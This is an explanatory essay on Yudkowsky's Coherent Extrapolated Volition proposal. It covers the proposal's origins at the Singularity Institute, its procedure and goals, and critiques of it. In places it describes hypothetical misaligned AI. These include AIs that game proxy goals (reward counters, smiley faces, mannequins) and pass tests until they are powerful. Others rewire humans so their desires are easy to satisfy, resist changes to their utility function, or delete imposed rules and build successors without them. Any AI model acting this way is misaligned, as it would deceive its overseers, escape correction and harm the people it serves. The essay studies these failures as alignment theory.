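# Coherent extrapolated volition: Yudkowsky's proposal and its parts

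## What the proposal says and the problem it answers

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal about what goal people should give a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual work. The American AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed it in his essay *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Roughly, the AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, had thought longer and had become more like the people they hope to be, and it should act where those wishes agree, rather than take orders or follow a moral code its programmers wrote. A later exposition, Tarleton's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2010), describes this as building a system to discover which goals people would choose for it on reflection, instead of programming in a particular moral theory.

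### What the Singularity Institute wanted to build

Yudkowsky wrote the essay for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small American nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The institute meant to build the AI itself. In its first bulletin, *The SIAI Voice*, Emerson (2004) announced a project to produce the world's first artificial general intelligence. It would be a "seed AI", a program that understands and improves its own code, and so gets better at improving it. The development team had two confirmed members, including Yudkowsky, and the institute was looking for donors to match a $10,000 grant for his subsistence salary. According to Emerson, the AI's design was nearly complete, but the theory of how to make it safe was not. The institute's policy was not to start anything that might endanger humanity until someone had proved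 that the net result would be good for everyone.

Yudkowsky's essay is a planning document, written when he thought he might have to choose the AI's goal himself. He said he was writing it because describing his current plans was one of his responsibilities.

"Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's name for a superintelligence whose goals are good for humans and stay so as it rewrites itself. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used the capitalized word "Friendly" for behavior that benefits people and does not harm them, and explicitly not for a copy of the human instinct for friendship. He also ruled out any safeguard that works only while the AI remains unintelligent or believes something false, since a program that keeps improving will outgrow both conditions. His glossary distinguished a weak superintelligence, which thinks as humans do but enormously faster, from a strong one, whose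 advantage over humans resembles a human's advantage over a chimpanzee or a dog. By 2004 he found the term "AI" itself misleading and preferred "Really Powerful Optimization Process", meaning something very good at steering the world toward particular outcomes, whether or not it resembles a mind.

### Three problems, of which CEV addresses one

The essay divides Friendly AI into three problems:

- keeping a goal fixed while the AI modifies itself;
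- choosing a good goal;
- designing a goal that does not automatically kill everyone.

A program that edits its own code might remove whatever made it care about people, so its goal has to survive self-modification. Yudkowsky thought ensuring this was relatively straightforward in theory. He thought the hard part was designing a goal that would not lead the program to kill everyone, and that choosing a good goal fell between the two in difficulty. He gave examples of the hard part but no real argument for the ranking.

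Two examples help show how choosing a good goal differs from designing one that isn't lethal. Suppose users press a reward button whenever an AI pleases them, and the AI's goal is the reward. It may fill the solar system with ever larger stored numbers that represent reward. Or suppose programmers train an AI to make humans smile, and it fills the solar system with tiny smiley faces. In both cases the programmers had something pleasant in mind, but something else satisfied the goal they installed. Yudkowsky had used an earlier version of the smile example against the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who proposed training an AI on human happiness as shown in faces, voices and body language. *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003) quotes Yudkowsky's objection that quintillions of miniature mannequins would satisfy that goal too. Worse, the flaw would stay hidden, because the AI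 would pass every test until it had the power to replace people with mannequins.

CEV answers only the question of which goal to choose. Yudkowsky writes in the essay, "It doesn't say how to do it," and compares it to explaining why you want to fly to London rather than explaining a Boeing 747. He thought the question still needed an answer, because a project could solve all the technical problems and then fail at the last step, much as successful revolutions often go on to wreak havoc. But he also worried that people would enjoy arguing about this part too much. On SL4, the mailing list where much of the early discussion took place, he charged people for speculating about what CEV would decide, but not for pointing out problems. A $10 donation to the institute bought 48 hours of speculation, and $1,000 bought a pass until the Singularity, the moment when technology produces greater-than-human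 intelligence.

This division protects the proposal from the objection that nobody knows how to program CEV, which the essay already concedes. But Yudkowsky also required the starting procedure to be "well-defined in an engineering sense", and a goal is not fully chosen until someone can state it precisely enough to tell whether a program has met it. Much of the later argument about CEV concerns how far the essay's wording can be turned into a specification of that kind.

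### The central sentence

The definition of CEV is a single long sentence, which Yudkowsky introduced as "poetic". It describes what humanity would wish under certain conditions, then says which of the resulting wishes count and who decides how to read them. Clause by clause:

- "if we knew more": replace people's factual mistakes with the truth.
- "thought faster": give them more time to think and, by Yudkowsky's stipulation, better thinking as well.
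- "were more the people we wished we were": follow their own hopes about their character, so that an impulse they would disown loses weight.
- "had grown up farther together": let them develop in one another's company, since nobody forms their views in a padded cell.
- "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges": where the future hangs on choices people have not yet made, keep the options open.
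- "where our wishes cohere rather than interfere": act on strong and clear agreement, which is not the same as a majority vote.
- "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated": count only those desires that a person would want counted.
- "interpreted as we wish that interpreted": allow the procedure to rewrite or replace itself if that is what people would want.

Three terms need explaining before any of this becomes a procedure.

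A person's **volition** is what they would want if their mistakes were corrected, as opposed to what they ask for or decide. The essay introduces the idea with a man who is looking for a diamond and picks the wrong one of two boxes. Yudkowsky's later restatement on Arbital, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, uses the example of a friend who asks you to bring orange juice from the refrigerator, where you find only lemonade. You bring the lemonade because you imagine your friend would ask for it if they knew what was there. You have extrapolated your friend's volition by adding better information to your model of their mind and predicting what they would then choose.

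A **dynamic** is the procedure that extrapolates a person's volition. It takes in knowledge about the person, which could be a complete readout of the brain or a rougher model, and produces a statement of their volition. Yudkowsky says only that the AI does "something complicated" in between. He pointed out that calling a program a "volition-extrapolating dynamic" doesn't guarantee that it extrapolates volition, since one could give that name to a program that imagines a man replaced by a potted plant and decodes the waving of the leaves. He expected that programmers would have to teach the real dynamic to an AI that was already generally intelligent, rather than write it as ordinary software. The version they start with is the **initial dynamic**.

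The **extrapolation base** is the set of people whose volitions the dynamic extrapolates. The term appears in the Arbital restatement, where the base is all humans now living, but not in the 2004 essay, which refers to humankind and the six billion people then alive. In the Arbital version, animals and the dead have no vote of their own, though the extrapolated volitions of the living may include giving them one.

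In the restatement's plainer version of the conditions, people would know everything the AI knows, think as fast as it does, consider all the arguments, understand themselves perfectly, and have better self-control. This version leaves out the 2004 sentence's condition about growing up together, so anyone specifying the procedure has to decide whether to keep that social part.

### From *Creating Friendly AI* to the 2004 essay

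A good deal of what became CEV was already in "The Actual Definition of Friendliness", a short section of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, which came out on 15 June 2001. That April, Yudkowsky (2001) had announced in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* that a first version of a long text on Friendly AI was circulating for comment.

That section treats a human being as three layers: the mental equipment that practically everyone shares, the abilities that vary along a bell curve, and the personal layer of beliefs and memories. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to ground its values in the first two layers and take nothing from its programmers' personal layer. The method was to overlay the preferences of all humans. Selfish preferences each favor a different person, so they spread out, while altruistic ones point the same way and add up. He compared the difference to that between ordinary light and a laser. He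 used the laser comparison again in 2004, along with the word "renormalization", which then meant that the dynamic rewrites itself as people's extrapolated volition would want, whereas in 2001 it had meant that the AI uses its whole system of values to judge the system's parts and how it came to have them.

The biggest change from the 2001 design to the 2004 design seems to be whose moral reasoning the AI follows. The 2001 design was meant to produce an AI with, in Yudkowsky's words, "all the structure of a human philosopher", which starts from what humans share and reasons from there by itself. In the 2004 design, the AI models people and predicts what their own reasoning would lead them to conclude.

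The proposal was first called "Collective Volition". In June 2004 the Foresight Institute (2004), a nanotechnology organization, ran a notice in which Yudkowsky said he had posted a non-technical essay with that title, an update to Friendly AI theory, on the SL4 wiki. The mailing list used the name too. When a member suggested that collective volition was data for a Friendly AI to consult, Yudkowsky (2004) disagreed in *Collective Volition*, a message of 12 June. He argued that an AI with the standing goal of satisfying human desires could succeed by altering humans until their desires were easy to satisfy. The AI he had in mind would treat its own decision-making as an approximation to what extrapolated humankind would *decide*, including decisions about the AI's own code.

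Some people still used the old name in 2005. *Iterated Collective Volition Extrapolation*, posted to the list that August, linked to the essay under the old name, and Hibbard's *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005) used it in its title that December. The essay now has the newer title, but traces of the older one remain in the text.

Within two days of writing the essay, Yudkowsky decided that he had confused two different purposes. In the final version he calls it already obsolete and warns that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005. He kept restating CEV afterward, though some readers have taken this passage to mean that he abandoned it. A later post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, summarizes CEV as superposing the "reflective equilibria" of the whole species and using the result to write new code over the AI. A reflective equilibrium is the set of views a person would settle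 into once their principles and particular judgments had stopped correcting each other. The Arbital page, to which he was still adding in 2023, recommends CEV only to people who are extremely confident that they can give an AI a complicated goal, and not for the first such AI they build. For that first AI, it suggests a Task AGI, a general AI that carries out limited jobs on instruction.

People still debate the proposal, mostly on the forum LessWrong, whose entry *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists posts on the subject up to April 2026. The entry also notes that usage has drifted, and people often say "CEV" to mean what an idealized version of one person would want, without involving an AI or combining that person's wishes with anyone else's.

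### The procedure in order

The essay explains the proposal's parts as they come up rather than listing them in order. Written as a procedure that someone would have to specify and run, the proposal has six steps.

1. **Model people.** The AI builds a model of every living person's mind, in as much detail as the later steps require. Yudkowsky thought quite crude models might do if all anyone wanted from CEV was emergency help on matters where nearly everyone would agree.

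2. **Improve the models.** The AI predicts what would happen if someone gave these people new knowledge, had them sit and think for a year, or watched them grow up for another fifty, in contact with one another. The output is a range of possible wishes for each person, because the future is partly unpredictable.

3. **Measure how firm the results are.** The essay names three ways in which an extrapolated wish can be weak. *Spread* is how unpredictable, intractable or random it is. *Muddle* is how far it contradicts itself. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain to the person as they are today, and how unsure the steps were that led to it.

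4. **Combine them.** The AI looks for *coherence*: strong agreement among many people's wishes that are low in spread and muddle and that meet no strong opposition. What it then does to the world on the strength of that agreement is its *influence*. Preventing something should take less agreement than bringing something about.

5. **Let the result rewrite the procedure.** The AI asks what procedure people would want in place of the one the programmers wrote. The answer may be a better way of extrapolating volition, or a constitution, or no AI at all.

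6. **Check before release.** A person whom Yudkowsky called the Last Judge may look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no before it takes effect. He was not sure that a finished theory would require one. Until the programmers set the AI irrevocably in motion they may switch it off, but they may not steer it.

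## What the procedure has to achieve

The six steps are a means to an end. Yudkowsky described that end in seven goals, which he gave as his reasons for choosing CEV over other plans. Anyone with a procedure to propose can use them as tests:

1. It should defend humans, the future of humankind and "humane nature", by which Yudkowsky meant the qualities people wish they had, rather than all the ones they do have.
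2. It should leave room for moral growth.
3. It should not leave humankind wishing forever that the programmers had done something differently.
4. It should not let the programmers hijack humanity's destiny.
5. It should give people alive today no motive to fight over the AI's starting program.
6. It should keep humankind ultimately in charge.
7. It should help people.

The Arbital restatement treats the seventh goal, helping people, as the source of the others. A naive helper gives people whatever they ask for, even orange juice they don't know is poisoned, and each element of CEV corrects some part of this naive idea of helping. Yudkowsky also said there were things he would not help people get even if they coherently wanted them, and he thought a CEV should refuse too. He never spelled out what those things are, and none of the seven goals settles it.

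The philosopher Nick Bostrom grouped the reasons differently in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He read three of them (defending humanity, avoiding regret and helping people) as versions of one point, that the AI should be humane and helpful and that nobody can write explicit rules for this without unwelcome surprises. He treated the other four as separate requirements.

### Why not a list of principles

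According to Yudkowsky, most people who thought about AI morality in 2004 wanted to program a short moral code into the AI. He called such codes the "Four Great Moral Principles" and put the Ten Commandments and Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics in the same class. He said none of the proposals he had seen allowed for the principles being wrong.

His main argument uses a utility function, a formula that gives every way the world could go a score for how good it is. Suppose that what people care about is a sum of separate parts:

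U(x) = U₁(x) + U₂(x) + … + U₂₄₅(x)

Here x is a possible future, and each term stands for one human drive. The number 245 is only illustrative, since Yudkowsky claims there are hundreds. Suppose a programmer copies the first ten into an AI as V₁ to V₁₀, and the AI looks for the future with the highest total. The copies are sloppy, so V₁ sometimes differs from U₁. A larger problem is that the AI's goal leaves out U₁₁ to U₂₄₅, so it will give up any amount of them for the slightest gain in the first ten. If the programmer included safety but left out liberty, people lose their liberty. Yudkowsky's example is the science fiction story *With Folded Hands*, in which robots protect people from pain and distress but ignore everything else that people love.

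Yudkowsky granted that human psychology doesn't run on utility functions. His argument doesn't depend on the exact sum, because a powerful optimizer that is indifferent to something has no reason to preserve it when it gets in the way. He also thought real proposals were worse than the formula implies, because their supporters wanted to transfer ten sentences to an AI without the emotions that lead a human listener to interpret them sensibly.

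Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, applied the same argument to actual moral theories. They imagined a "Golem Genie" that will return in fifty years, demand a consistent set of moral principles and enforce it across the universe until the end of time. The genie has enormous power and takes its instructions literally. Told to maximize pleasure, it fills the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating one pleasant experience. A machine told to minimize human suffering could painlessly kill everyone. A machine told to satisfy human desires might find it easiest to rewire people to want only to lie quietly on the ground.

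Adding rules doesn't help much, according to Muehlhauser and Helm. A rule outside the machine's goals is an obstacle to those goals, and the machine can delete it or build a second machine without it. A rule inside the goals needs exact definitions of words like "harm" and "human".

The genie makes these mistakes largely because it is literal. A machine that understood "do not harm people" as the speaker meant it would not make them. But Yudkowsky had already considered such a machine. Even if an AI took in the commandments as an attentive human student would, he wrote, "you'd lose everything that wasn't in the Ten Commandments". Better understanding of language therefore answers the objection that a machine would misread a list, but not the separate objection that the list would leave things out.

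A complete list would answer the second. The Arbital page cites the philosopher William Frankena's list of things good in themselves, which starts with life, consciousness and activity and has dozens of entries, but describes even that list as incomplete. People also can't just look inward and write down the rest. Muehlhauser and Helm cite an experiment in which men chose the more attractive of two photographed faces and then had to explain their choice. Sometimes the researchers secretly swapped the photographs. Very few of the men noticed, and the others explained why they preferred the face they had just rejected. One said he liked the woman's smile, although the woman he had actually chosen looked solemn.

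Christian Rovner, one of Yudkowsky's correspondents, pointed out that without fixed principles, nothing stops the extrapolated majority from overruling a right that ought to hold whatever anyone thinks. Yudkowsky agreed that CEV did not rule this out. He replied that an AI can find out which rights are inalienable only by consulting the people who believe in them, and that a programmer who writes in a bill of rights has taken over the world. He guessed that the program CEV selected to replace itself would contain such a bill, but he would not write one himself because he expected to get at least three out of ten rights wrong. He instead accepted the risk that a majority would be selfish enough to vote for something terrible.

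### Moral growth and permanent regret

As an example of recent moral growth, Yudkowsky noted that people not much older than he was could remember when Black Americans had to ride in the back of the bus. He asked which present customs might later look just as bad. His candidates included keeping chimpanzees in cages, sending children to school and leaving people ignorant of the basic laws of physics. The procedure should be able to discover such a mistake before people do.

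The Arbital page makes the problem harder by imagining that the ancient Greeks had to program a superintelligence. If they had given it their own values, the page suggests, it would have optimized for glorious deaths in battle, and later generations would have been stuck with that goal. The problem is what the Greeks should program instead if they have noticed that people change their minds and that they themselves may be wrong.

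If ancient Greeks were building an AI, several natural ways of choosing its values would fail. They couldn't let its values drift, since "not every change is an improvement". They couldn't tell it to move toward liberal democratic values, because they wouldn't know that was the destination. They also couldn't have it predict what civilization will think in a thousand years and adopt that. The AI's own actions would affect the answer, and if it did nothing, people might by then have accidentally altered their brains to feel constant bliss. Telling it to do what is right would fail too, because the AI needs a question it can compute, and the word "right" doesn't give it one.

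The page's solution is to describe which kinds of change count as progress without saying where they lead. A change in someone's moral beliefs counts if it would come from learning new facts, considering more arguments or understanding themselves better. The Greeks could have written down that rule without knowing whether their belief in glorious death would survive it. Muehlhauser and Helm list the same advantage for this whole family of approaches, which let values keep developing, whereas a fixed code would keep them as they were when it was written.

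The solution assumes that the kinds of change it approves are improvements. A Greek who thought that long reflection makes men soft would regard them as a form of decay, and he could reasonably object that the procedure was biased against him. Yudkowsky would presumably reply that some criterion is unavoidable, and that this one at least favors no particular conclusion. The claim that more facts and arguments would lead people away from battle, or away from segregated buses, is a prediction. Yudkowsky wrote that extrapolating volition "seeks out the light in human nature", but added that he wasn't sure about this part.

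The goal of avoiding permanent regret covers the case where the programmers get it wrong anyway. Yudkowsky started from the problem that a self-modifying AI with a fixed utility function won't let anyone change that function, because the change would score badly under the current one. An escape clause added as a separate goal would have to compete with the AI's other goals. He argued that in CEV the escape is part of the goal. If people would not want their extrapolated wishes carried out, then carrying them out means replacing the system or shutting it down in an orderly way. The AI also looks ahead for objections, so that "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now".

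Having the AI check whether people want it gone protects them better against bad conclusions than against a bad definition of wanting. If the programmers have misdefined what it means to want something, the AI will use the same faulty definition in that check. Yudkowsky conceded that getting the definition to match what people intuitively want might be too hard, and said he would trust no design until he saw it work.

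### Programmers without extra votes

Yudkowsky called the programmers of a Friendly AI "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no larger vote than anyone else. But they have to write the first definition of volition, and once the AI has rewritten itself, different acceptable definitions might lead to different final systems, each best by its own standard. Yudkowsky did not claim that the programmers could avoid influencing the result, and he acknowledged that handing decisions to humanity is itself a decision.

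Yudkowsky wanted to exclude influence that anyone could deliberately use to steer the outcome. A bird chirping outside the programmers' window might change the next billion years, but nobody would fight over the bird. The choices in the starting program would concern mathematical viewpoints and training games, with no mention of Democrats or Republicans. If some outcome depended on the random numbers fed into the program, he proposed to generate them by rolling thirteen dice and then auction the dice on eBay.

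Later writing in the same tradition presents this as less of a problem. *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* argues that alignment researchers have already made real progress on how to pass the decision along, and that the problem doesn't look very tricky because there are many careful, indirect ways to approach it. It also argues that anyone able to solve alignment in time will have shown a high degree of competence and sanity. That may be true, but technical competence is weak evidence that someone will give up power once they have it, and Yudkowsky's fourth goal requires them to do so.

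### Would anyone have a reason to fight?

Yudkowsky uses two characters to argue for the fifth goal. The first is Dennis, who thinks it only fair that he should own the world. Critics used people like Dennis to argue that no procedure can be fair to everyone, since Dennis will always object. Yudkowsky replied by asking the critics what they wanted him to do about it. He would delete their own names from any advice before reading it, so they could not advise him to give them the world. They would have to recommend a general policy toward people who demand the world for themselves, which would presumably be to ignore them. He observed that nobody had yet objected on their own behalf, only on Dennis's.

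People sometimes asked Yudkowsky what would happen if al-Qaeda programmers wrote an AI. He first answered that they would fail like everyone else, and their AI would fill the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an instead of tiny smiley faces. He then made the question harder by supposing that the programmers were brilliant enough to solve the technical problems and cautious enough to fear their own mistakes, but kept all their present morals.

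One of these programmers asks the others to imagine an atheistic American Jew writing a superintelligence, and to find advice that would stop even him from ruining the future of Islam. A colleague suggests telling him to study the Qur'an and implement it. Another replies that he would never take that advice, and that the exercise is meant to find rules strong enough to rescue someone from deep errors he can't see. The best way to persuade him would be to offer advice that he would also want the programmers to follow.

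Yudkowsky then considers what the terrorists would advise him to build. He thinks they would tell him not to trust his present self and to extrapolate a version of himself who knew more and had thought longer. Still worried about his influence, they would tell him to include the whole world. They would prefer to include only Muslims, but he would never accept that. Since only about a quarter of the world is Muslim, they would also want him to extrapolate quite far, to where they expect everyone to have seen the truth of Islam. Beyond that, where present people could no longer understand the results, both sides would leave the decision to the nearer, comprehensible extrapolations. Their advice is roughly CEV, which is also what he would advise them to build.

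Bostrom's version replaces the programmers with an Afghan member of the Taliban and a member of the Swedish Humanist Association. Neither would like a compromise such as schooling girls only up to a certain grade. But both could endorse CEV, because each believes that people would agree with him if they were better informed and less prejudiced.

The Arbital page draws a comparison with science. A physicist named Millikan believes that an electron's mass is 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams, and his rival Nannikan believes it is 9.1 × 10⁻³⁴. Each would hate to see the other's number programmed into an AI, and neither wants the compromise of 9.1 × 10⁻³¹, which both think is wrong. They might still agree to give the AI the rules of probability and a preference for simple explanations, and let it work out the mass, even though they expect different answers.

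The comparison is weakest where the argument most needs it, because both physicists know that an electron has one mass, whereas Yudkowsky thought it unlikely that every human implicitly has the same moral question in mind. Two people might therefore correctly expect their extrapolated wishes to conflict. The page gives a fallback argument for this case. Suppose Alice wants the AI to follow her extrapolated volition, and Bob wants it to follow his. To win over Carol, Dennis and Evelyn, Alice has to convince them that her volition will turn out closer to theirs than Bob's will. According to this argument, once everyone is debating whose volition best matches everyone else's, they may as well extrapolate everyone's volition.

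Both arguments also depend on people not knowing the result. The terrorists cooperate because they expect Islam to win, and Yudkowsky said he did not want them to find out that everyone would end up an atheist. The Arbital page notes that agreement is easier before the AI has produced an answer, or if it never reveals one. So the motive to fight could return once someone had a decent forecast of what CEV would choose. Even without a forecast, believers might refuse to cooperate if they think that people reach the truth through grace and that more study may lead them away from it.

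Yudkowsky wrote that he didn't know whether the projects would have anything to fight over if one excluded those run by people like Dennis and those too careless to fear their own mistakes. He thought the remaining projects would probably agree that they didn't know either, and that they could agree not to care until someone did.

### Counting everyone equally

Even people who accept all this can disagree about how much weight each person should get. A commenter on the Arbital page raised this objection using the page's own characters. Alice wants equal weight for every living person. Bob wants equal weight for every creature that an AI could plausibly extrapolate. Carol, who is rich, wants to weight people by their current influence, and old-fashioned Dennis wants to count every human who has ever lived. Evelyn, who has many children, wants to give weight to the people who would have existed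 in future generations. The commenter thought none of these options stood out enough to settle the disagreement.

Deleting names, which worked so well on the original Dennis, does nothing here. Carol's rule mentions nobody, and it still favors Carol.

The commenter further argued that equal weights seem badly suited to preventing conflict. To keep people cooperating, the natural approach is to give each of them enough influence that they have no incentive to break away. But equal weights sharply cut the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator, and a project needs their cooperation. The commenter also imagined becoming dictator of the world tomorrow and trying not to be a jerk. People could justifiably complain whether the commenter redistributed all resources equally or left everything as it is. A much richer future might satisfy people who just want to live happy, normal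 lives, but many people care how the rest of the world goes, and those wishes compete however plentiful resources are.

Yudkowsky doubted that his answer would satisfy the commenter, but he added a section to the page explaining the choice of "the people who are still alive". He appealed to a Schelling point, an option that people settle on without bargaining because it stands out. The living are easy to define as a group, and they include everyone in the current political process. If most extrapolated people think that a dead person such as the physicist Leo Szilard deserves a say, they can give him one, and if they don't, he "won't rise from the grave and rebuke us". Chimpanzees and aliens don't sponsor AI projects or withdraw support from them. Including animals from the start might also build in an error, because their extrapolated wishes could be very strange, and people who care about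 animals can use some of their own influence to protect them.

The page also includes small children and uncontacted tribes, though they can't make trouble for anyone either. Its reasons are that ignoring powerless living people seems much worse than ignoring the dead, that these people will live in the future the AI shapes, that their relatives might take offense, and that including them keeps the boundary simple. A commenter replying to *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* made a similar practical point about excluding fanatics, saying that leaving people out, or building in a morality, makes it harder for everyone else to agree on a target.

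The page's reasoning doesn't fully justify counting everyone equally. It leaves out the dead and the animals partly because they can't protest, but by that standard a president or a major investor should get extra weight, since they can do more than protest. It includes children and uncontacted tribes because leaving them out would be unfair, but fairness is what Carol disputes. Equal weights have one practical advantage over her rule, because any other formula needs numbers for wealth, influence or contribution, which every party would contest.

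Weighting people by wisdom has the same problem. When Samantha Atkins, another correspondent, suggested that a rare few might have the best vision for humanity, Yudkowsky answered that programmers who choose the criteria for wisdom are taking over the world by proxy. If the best people aren't good enough, the AI must extrapolate them, so it might as well extrapolate everyone. Giving each person a separate wish would avoid weights, but he rejected that as a starting point because nobody could reverse it later.

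"Equal" also needs a careful definition, because a rule that looks fair can give one person complete control. Cederborg's *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025) considers an AI that rescales everyone's utility function to have the same variance and then maximizes the sum. Suppose Bob scores one option 1 and all the others 0. With n options, the variance of his scores is roughly 1/n, so rescaling it to 1 puts his favorite about √n points above everything else. Someone whose scores are evenly spread has only about 3.5 points between best and worst, however many options there are. Bob therefore outvotes eight billion such people once n passes about 8 × 10²⁰, and the number of possible futures is far larger than that.

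### The change to direct voting

An AI that acts on predictions about people may not leave those people in charge. Yudkowsky answered that CEV would by itself turn into ordinary voting, so humanity would never hand its destiny to "an external god".

A person's present decisions already carry some weight in their extrapolated volition. If their future self would predictably be horrified by a decision, that reaction can outweigh it, even though it comes from a longer and less certain extrapolation. As people learn more and gain experience, their decisions should conflict with their volitions less often, and the AI will have fewer grounds for overriding them. Eventually their direct vote could determine their volition, without anyone having to schedule the change or write a special rule for it. Yudkowsky thought direct voting was a bad idea only because people's decisions don't match their volitions,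 so his objection would no longer apply once they did.

Until then, Yudkowsky wanted the AI to give humanity emergency help and breathing space to grow up. He guessed that it would hurt people if a CEV argued with them or even displayed its reasoning. They might stop inventing their own philosophies and just ask their volitions for answers, and if they only ever did that, there would be nothing to extrapolate from. He also denied that CEV would have any moral authority. If it disagreed with him, he would feel no obligation to change his mind, because he needed to make his own decisions to grow up and vote.

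But the AI that measures the gap between what people decide and what they would want keeps its reasoning private, so if it overrides a vote, the voters can't tell whether they have more growing up to do or the AI has misjudged them. Yudkowsky gave no figure for how small the gap must become, and he didn't say whether each person's vote would take effect when that person was ready or everyone would have to wait for the slowest. The gap might not shrink steadily, either, because people who gain new powers also face new decisions, and they may be as bad at those as they once were at the old ones.

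## From what people ask for to what they want

If what people want can differ from what they decide, we need a way to identify what they want without simply inferring it from their decisions. Yudkowsky does this with an example about a man named Fred and two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred guesses that the diamond is in box A and asks for that box, but his helper knows it is in box B.

The essay gives no figures, but a few make the example easier to follow. Say Fred thinks box A is 70% likely to hold the diamond and box B 30%, and that a diamond is worth 100 to him and an empty box is worth nothing. Then box A is worth 0.7 × 100 = 70 to him and box B is worth 0.3 × 100 = 30, so he asks for A. If he learns that the diamond is in box B, A drops to 0 and B rises to 100, so he asks for B. His decision has changed, but a diamond is still worth 100 to him. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred decides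 on box A while his volition is box B. Guessing is worth 70 to Fred and looking inside first would guarantee him 100, so he should be willing to give up as much as 30 to look.

People don't really have such numbers in their heads. In his June 2004 message about collective volition, Yudkowsky wrote that in the original mathematics of expected utility, "wanting is deduced from deciding". A mathematician can summarize someone's decisions with a scale of values like Fred's if those decisions follow certain rules of consistency, but human decisions don't reliably do so. That is one reason the message has the AI work out what people would decide, a question that can have an answer even when no such scale exists.

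Arbital has an example of someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No set of scores fits all three preferences, because onions would have to score higher than themselves. A helper could find out which topping the person would choose from all three, which they would most enjoy, or what they would ask for if someone explained that their preferences are circular. Or the helper could let the person choose the toppings and only make sure the pizza isn't poisoned.

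### What is wrong with handing over box A

Suppose the helper hands over box A and considers the job done, since Fred got what he asked for. Yudkowsky gives four ways of saying what is wrong with this:

- Box A disappointed Fred, and he would have been happier with box B.
- Anyone who knew the facts could predict that Fred would regret choosing A and would be content with B.
- Fred was after the diamond's box, whichever that was, and named A only because of a wrong guess.
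- Fred would have picked B if he had known where the diamond was.

All four are true of Fred, but small changes to the story would make some of them false and leave the others true. Suppose box A contains a convincing glass diamond, and Fred dies believing it is real. He is never disappointed and never regrets his choice, but he still didn't get the diamond he wanted, and he would still have picked box B if he had known. A drug that made Fred love empty boxes would have much the same effect.

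The difference becomes serious when the helper is powerful enough to change Fred. In a later post, *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008), Yudkowsky gave a numerical example of his earlier warning that an AI told to satisfy people might alter them instead. The AI gives 20 points to a world with 20 units of something its programmer weakly desires, and 60 points to a world with 30 units of something he strongly desires. If he weakly desires something rare, the AI can score higher by making him strongly desire something plentiful, such as iron atoms. A rule against altering the programmer doesn't solve this, because talking to him also alters him, so the rule would forbid that too. An AI that judges its help by how people feel afterward has the same incentive to change them. To avoid this, it has to use what the person wanted before it influenced him.

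Fred's present aim and his better-informed choice can differ too. Suppose the diamond belongs to his sister, though he doesn't know it, and he would never knowingly take it from her. He still wants the box with the diamond, and he would pick B if he learned only where the diamond was. If he also learned whose it was, he would pick neither box. So what Fred would choose depends on how much knowledge the procedure adds.

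An answer based on Fred's present aims has a different problem, because he has no aims on many of the questions a superintelligence would have to settle. Yudkowsky imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer and asks what he thinks the code of a Friendly AI should look like. Fred would need years of teaching before he could answer, and chance events along the way might lead him to write quite different programs. But some of his present wishes do bear on the question. Even if he has never heard of paperclips or the solar system, he would not want an AI to turn the solar system into paperclips.

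This is probably why Yudkowsky defined CEV by what people would want if they knew more, although he also treats predictable regret as evidence throughout the essay. One can ask what Fred would choose even about matters he has never considered. But the imagined Fred may be very different from the real one, a gap Yudkowsky calls distance.

### How to help Fred

Knowing that Fred's volition is box B doesn't tell the helper what to do about it. Yudkowsky lists six possibilities without ranking them. They differ in how much of Fred's own judgment they leave in place:

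| What the helper does | What this respects | What this overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Advises Fred to ask for B | His choice, and his right to judge the advice | Nothing, but he may ignore it and lose the diamond |
| Opens both boxes and lets him look | His choice, which he now makes with the facts | Nothing, unless he wanted to guess |
| Hands him box B | His wish for the diamond | His request |
| Destroys box A with a flamethrower | His wish for the diamond, since only B is left | His power to choose |
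| Quietly moves the diamond into A | Both his request and his wish for the diamond | His understanding of what happened |
| Lets him take A and learn from it | His request, and perhaps a wish to choose better in future | His wish for this diamond |

Moving the diamond into box A gives Fred both the box he asked for and the diamond he wanted, so he has nothing to complain about. But he will think he guessed correctly, and he may be more careless with the next pair of boxes. Letting him fail avoids this, but the helper then has to assume that Fred cares more about becoming a careful chooser than about this diamond, which is a bolder guess about his volition than handing him box B requires.

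To choose among the six, the helper needs to know both what Fred wants from the boxes and how he wants other people to help him. Similarly, in the Arbital pizza example, vegetarians might enjoy pepperoni most, but giving it to them is not helping.

### Different rules for friends and genies

Believing in volitions can give people an excuse to ignore what others say, so Yudkowsky warned in the essay that people should not, in everyday life, extrapolate a friend's volition past the point where the friend would readily agree. He wrote that people are unreliable at this kind of prediction, and that evolution has made them too eager to interfere in each other's lives and call it kindness. If Fred says he has heard the argument and still disagrees, others should accept his answer. Nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. Yudkowsky mentioned parents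 and children as an exception that society recognizes, but called such exceptions dangerous.

Yudkowsky did not extend the rule to AI. In his example, someone gives Fred a genie, which tries to explain why Fred's wish is dangerous. Fred indignantly orders it to stop talking back, so it grants the wish, and the wish kills him. Yudkowsky didn't think giving Fred such a genie would count as helping him, and he saw little moral difference between "murder by genie bottle and murder by bullet". He concluded that genies are not human and that "different precautions apply".

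Both of his reasons for the rule look weaker for a superintelligence, which should predict people far better than their friends can and has no evolutionary history of meddling. But its programmers do have that history, and they write the first definition of Fred's volition. A badly chosen goal can also give an AI a reason to interfere with people, even without that history, as in the example of the iron atoms. Apart from those two reasons, the rule between friends also limits the damage when a helper is wrong, and Fred probably can't walk away from a mistaken superintelligence as he could from a mistaken friend.

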